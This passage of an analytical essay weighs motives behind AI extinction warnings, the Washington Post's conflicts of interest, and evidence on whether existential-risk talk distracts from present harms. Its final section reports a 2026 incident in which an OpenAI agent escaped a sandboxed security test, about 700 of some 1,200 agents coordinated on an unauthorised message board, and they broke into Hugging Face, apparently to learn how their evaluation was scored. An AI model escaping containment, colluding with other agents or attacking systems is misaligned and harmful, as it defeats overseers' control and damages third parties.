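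But critics also saw a commercial motive for the opposite request. The Post's faction guide reported that some suspected Musk of supporting a six-month pause because he was starting his own lab and needed time to catch up. If asking for a pause and not asking for one are both self-interested, we can't learn much about either proposal from the motive.

A speaker's motive also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. If Altman would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning helps OpenAI, then his warning isn't evidence for or against the danger. The same applies to donors. The Post noted that AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 survey of researchers, had received money from four organisations close to effective altruism. That is a good reason to check the survey's questions and response rate, but the results should be judged on those rather than on who funded the group.

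Some people who signed the extinction statement had less to gain. Hinton, whose name came first along with Bengio's, had already left Google, and PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* noted that many of the others were researchers and university professors. An essay in Undark anticipated this point, arguing that AI scientists can more easily persuade people that their work is important if the public believes AI could end human existence. Academics do want grants and attention, so they also had something to gain. Still, Hinton had retired with little left to prove, and a scientist looking for prestige might hesitate to tell the world that his life's work could be a disaster.

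The fear of AI also predates the products. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that there was little money or status in working on AI risk. Marketing may explain why executives took up the argument in 2023, but not where it came from.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence of their motives than their statements in 2023, because some of it was expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company that thought the dangers were only a sales pitch would have little reason to stop work on its best models, though it might fear lawsuits,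 for example. A short pause after a security failure is also much less than the March 2023 signatories had wanted.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted their claim that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than the pauses, because the limits would also apply to rivals, could loosen over time, and require nothing of OpenAI until other labs agree. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Kantrowitz could fairly say that OpenAI was again asking for a rule and offering to help write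 it.

A group of chatbot subscribers has sued over this suspicion. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), they allege that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competitors who all agree to produce less can sometimes charge more, so the theory isn't absurd, but so far it is only an allegation. The suit also gives executives a reason to keep quiet, which counts against the view that warnings are simply good for business.

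Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 offers a more direct test. If fear of extinction attracted investors, the company should have emphasised it in its filing for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like it came from a normal company. Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes existential risk very seriously, may have wanted stronger language than most readers would, but his reading counts against the simplest version of Merchant's argument. Anthropic seems to have thought that talk of doom would put investors off, at least when it was asking them for tens of billions of dollars.

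### The Post's own interests

The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, has a financial interest in Anthropic through Amazon. He founded Amazon and is still its executive chairman and largest shareholder. He bought the Post in 2013 for $250 million. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon had invested roughly $18 billion, and its stake was worth about $161 billion. The stake carries no votes, but it could rise to 23.6% if Amazon converts all its convertible loans into shares. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

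Those figures can't explain the 2023 articles, because Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic that September, two months after the last of them. Amazon already had an interest in AI, though, because it rented out computing power and owned companies that the debate touched. The faction guide lists one of them, the video-streaming service Twitch, among the firms that had laid off AI ethics staff. ITPro Today's reprint doesn't disclose that Amazon owns Twitch or that Bezos owns the Post. The guide should have disclosed this even though the mention was unflattering to Twitch, and the original may have done so.

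The Post's news reporters usually disclose Bezos's interests in the subjects they cover. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, found three editorials in two weeks that didn't mention Bezos's financial or corporate interest in their subjects, but wrote that reporters still disclosed such interests routinely. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) found a similar difference in June 2026. Opinion pieces in favour of data centres often left out Bezos's interest, while news stories were generally consistent about disclosing it and more sceptical of the data centres. A spokesperson said that editorials which mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way" are meant to make his ownership clear.

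The paper now also has a financial tie to OpenAI. Under a partnership that OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 April 2025, ChatGPT shows summaries and quotations from the Post's articles and links to them. Washingtonian reported that OpenAI pays the paper for this, but Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* reported that the two had not disclosed the terms. Digiday noted that the announcement, unlike those of some earlier publishers' deals, did not mention using the articles to train OpenAI's models.

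There is no evidence that Bezos or OpenAI influenced the Post's reporting on existential risk. In 2017 Marty Baron, then the executive editor, said of the paper's coverage that Bezos "doesn't get involved in it at all" (Fortune, 2017), but Baron had left by 2023, so he can't vouch for these articles. Bezos has intervened in the opinion section, which is separate from the newsroom. He blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024 and later ordered a focus on "personal liberties and free markets", both after the articles were published. It is also unclear what coverage an owner with a stake in AI would have wanted in 2023, since critics thought fear helped sell AI and Andreessen thought it would hold AI back.

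Bezos's ownership affected the coverage most clearly when the paper later cut its staff. Michigan Public's *Bezos orders deep job cuts at 'Washington Post'* (2026) reported that the Post laid off a third of its workforce on his orders on 4 February 2026. *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most* counted more than 300 layoffs, including 14 on the technology desk. The larger team that covered technology, science, health and business fell from 80 people to 33. Tiku was among those laid off, according to Roush's *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (2026). CJR's *What the Post Cuts Will Do* (2026) reported that the San Francisco bureau would shrink drastically, but that the executive editor, Matt Murray, still listed technology as a priority.

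The Post also dismissed the reporter who covered Amazon. Money is enough to explain the dismissal, though it looks bad. The layoffs reached every part of the newsroom, and the publisher had told staff in 2024 that the paper had lost $177 million over two years. But the Post now has far fewer people to report on AI companies, while its owner has much more at stake in them than he did in 2023.

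## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Newspapers face similar choices, and one with fewer technology reporters has to leave more stories out. De Vynck reported the argument near the top of the 20 May article, and Gebru put it most bluntly in Tiku's Stanford article: "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other ethicists told Tiku that the AI safety movement drowned out calls to deal with racist mortgage algorithms and with models that use artists' work without paying them.

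The Post's other main source was a reply to the pause letter from the four researchers who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, who wanted people to focus instead on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. De Vynck didn't report what they proposed to do about these practices. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The four also agreed with parts of the pause letter, including at least one of the rules it proposed. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such ideas.

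Some critics went further and accused the companies of distracting people on purpose, as Bender did in a tweet that Goudarzi quoted. Critics can argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms without making that accusation, or even believing that the danger is imaginary. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepted that somebody should think about the long term, but complained that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen". One topic it said people were neglecting was a tax on AI companies to pay for the arts.

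The argument has four steps:

1. People and institutions have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of it.
3. Without that talk, the same attention would have gone to AI's present harms.
4. Because it doesn't go there, lawmakers regulate those harms less, or later, than they otherwise would.

Few people dispute that attention is limited, and a count of headlines from 2023 would show that extinction took some of it. Showing what people would have focused on otherwise is much harder. That would require comparing readers, newspapers or parliaments that heard a lot about extinction with similar ones that heard little. For regulation, the evidence would be bills on bias or privacy that stalled because lawmakers were busy with extinction risk.

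Talk of extinction may also have drawn attention from causes unrelated to AI, rather than from AI's present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to, so a whole society can fix on one subject. It warned that AI extinction could push aside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than biased algorithms. Tiku's article has an example of each possibility. Mukobi, the Stanford organiser, had come to AI safety from animal welfare. Edwards had expected his students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some of them cared more about rogue AI.

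### What frightening headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

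One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

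The frightening headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument is about present harms, and the table shows how the headlines affected ratings of those.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
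|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February increase was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't recur in June. The June study wasn't an exact repeat, since all of its participants were American and half of the May participants were British. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

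This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a participant could rate both dangers a ten, while a senator with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. Critics such as Gebru fear that a story about extinction takes the place of a story about mortgages, and the experiment can't measure that loss because its control group read no headlines. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce months of coverage.

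### What lawmakers, funders and editors did

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, reads the experiments in much the same way, as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. To answer that, we have to look at what institutions did.

In May 2023, when the alarm was near its height, Fortune (2023) reported that the White House had called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss near-term and long-term risks. It also reported that European lawmakers were hurrying to finish their AI rules. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk.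 The organisers said they weren't playing down present harms, but thought existing international talks and national governments could handle them better.

In late 2023, a researcher in AI governance who leaned towards the safety camp considered these policies along with four other kinds of evidence, including Google searches. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright, but also with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model is valid only if no hidden cause drives interest in both subjects, and the researcher admitted that such causes probably existed.

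The researcher also found that Bender and other well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during the months of alarm. Journalists who write about extinction need someone to give the opposing view, as the Post's articles show, so the attention to extinction may have brought the critics part of their audience. Funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so this one is weak evidence about the longer run.

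The last comparison was with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. This comparison was mostly inconclusive, because rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under some control, and they might have cleaned the air faster if they had not taken up climate change.

By the end, the researcher no longer thought the question important, because how much attention existential risk deserves depends on the size of the risk, not on whether it distracts from other problems. That seems right, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to set an agenda while experts still disagree about the size of the risk.

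Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used this analysis in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* to reconstruct the distraction argument in philosophical form. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

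They found little support for either half of the distraction argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the boom and the fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. In 2024, something close to the opposite of what the argument predicts happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

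One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, but a bigger problem is that the reconstruction's premises omit the simplest part of Gebru's complaint, which is that attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues address this only later, when they reply that attention isn't always zero-sum and that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. But ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could still have gained less attention than they would have without the talk of extinction, a difference nobody has measured.

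Some legislators have accepted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee responsible would not, however, rule out a catastrophe.

The Post's editors have a mixed record. De Vynck's May article gave more space to present harms than to existential risk, and *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people judge risks in public, groups Tiku's Stanford article with an editorial in the journal Nature as dismissive of existential risk. But the Post's report on the July hearing left out elections and put bioweapons in the headline, a small example of a distant danger displacing a nearer one. Quoting the critics may have had a similar effect,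 since an article about whether talk of extinction distracts from biased mortgage decisions is still not about the decisions themselves.

### Whether people can deal with both

The usual reply is that people can worry about both extinction and present harms. Aguirre told De Vynck that AI escaping human control was worth worrying about along with present-day problems. When the extinction statement came out, Hendrycks argued that it would be equally reckless to address only present harms or to ignore them. This is hard to fault as advice about what to believe, and the answers in the Zurich experiments suggest that most people already follow it.

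The argument that concern about extinction does not crowd out concern about present harms is less convincing for money and time, which are limited. Still, money spent on extinction risk would not necessarily have gone to present harms. Open Philanthropy chose rogue AI partly because others neglected it, so without that cause it would more likely have funded work on pandemics than on mortgage algorithms. The critics have a stronger case about legislators' time, because a parliament that has set aside a month for AI must choose which AI problems to address.

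A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on attention, is that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that reckless or malicious people with AI would become dangerous well before any rogue machine did, and that rules written with rogue machines in mind could strengthen the companies that already control the technology. If so, worrying about both dangers doesn't solve the problem. Whether this happens depends on the rule. A licence that only the richest labs can afford would concentrate power, while a duty to publish safety tests probably wouldn't. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that remedies can differ, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal.

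Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Tiku that both kinds of harm arise because AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. This fits a hiring program that turns out to reject women, but not surveillance software or a model that a company deliberately trained on artists' work without paying them. Those systems do what their makers want, and critics object to the makers. Research on making AI obey its programmers would not address most of Gebru's complaint.

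### The argument in 2026

The argument returned in force in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. In her Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that, whatever the three really believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But her examples also weaken her argument, since people had evidently noticed the data centres despite three years of talk about extinction.

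Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, made a similar case the same day, adding that people who work in the industry are less reliable judges of its future. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) suggested instead that exaggeration itself causes harm, because people who overstate what AI can do encourage hospitals and armies to use it before it is ready. This is easier to investigate than distraction, because someone could ask the hospitals why they bought the software.

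Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder view. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he also wanted policies encouraging companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Not everyone on the left agrees with The Intercept and Jacobin. In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, Current Affairs takes the catastrophic dangers seriously, whether or not they include extinction, and asks why private companies should have such power over the future.

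By then an incident had made it harder to separate present harms from future ones. In July 2026 an attacker broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. Days later OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own agent, an AI that carries out tasks by itself. According to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), the agent had escaped during a security test from an environment meant to keep it off the internet.

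Early reports described a single agent. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), and a "warning shot" in August, according to Muncaster (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine.

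The break-in was a present harm that happened because a company lost control of its AI, though it was far from causing extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which resembles Russell's example of a system that pursues its objective by means its designers never considered. Hooker had told De Vynck in 2023 that "most risk compounds from limitations that are currently present", and the break-in fits her description of gradual change better than it fits a sudden takeover. The ethics camp can also treat it as an ordinary case of corporate negligence. California did so in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

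California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, was already in force when the agents escaped. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. It covers catastrophic risks, defined by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These risks include attacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law does not address biased mortgages or unpaid artists. But two weeks later Newsom signed a separate law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide, which weakens the case for calling SB 53 a distraction.

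SB 53 also meets some of the ethics camp's demands, although it is a law about catastrophe. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) lists SB 53's main requirements as published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. These provide some of the transparency and accountability that Gebru and her co-authors asked for in 2023. The law does not address their third demand, an end to exploitative labour practices.
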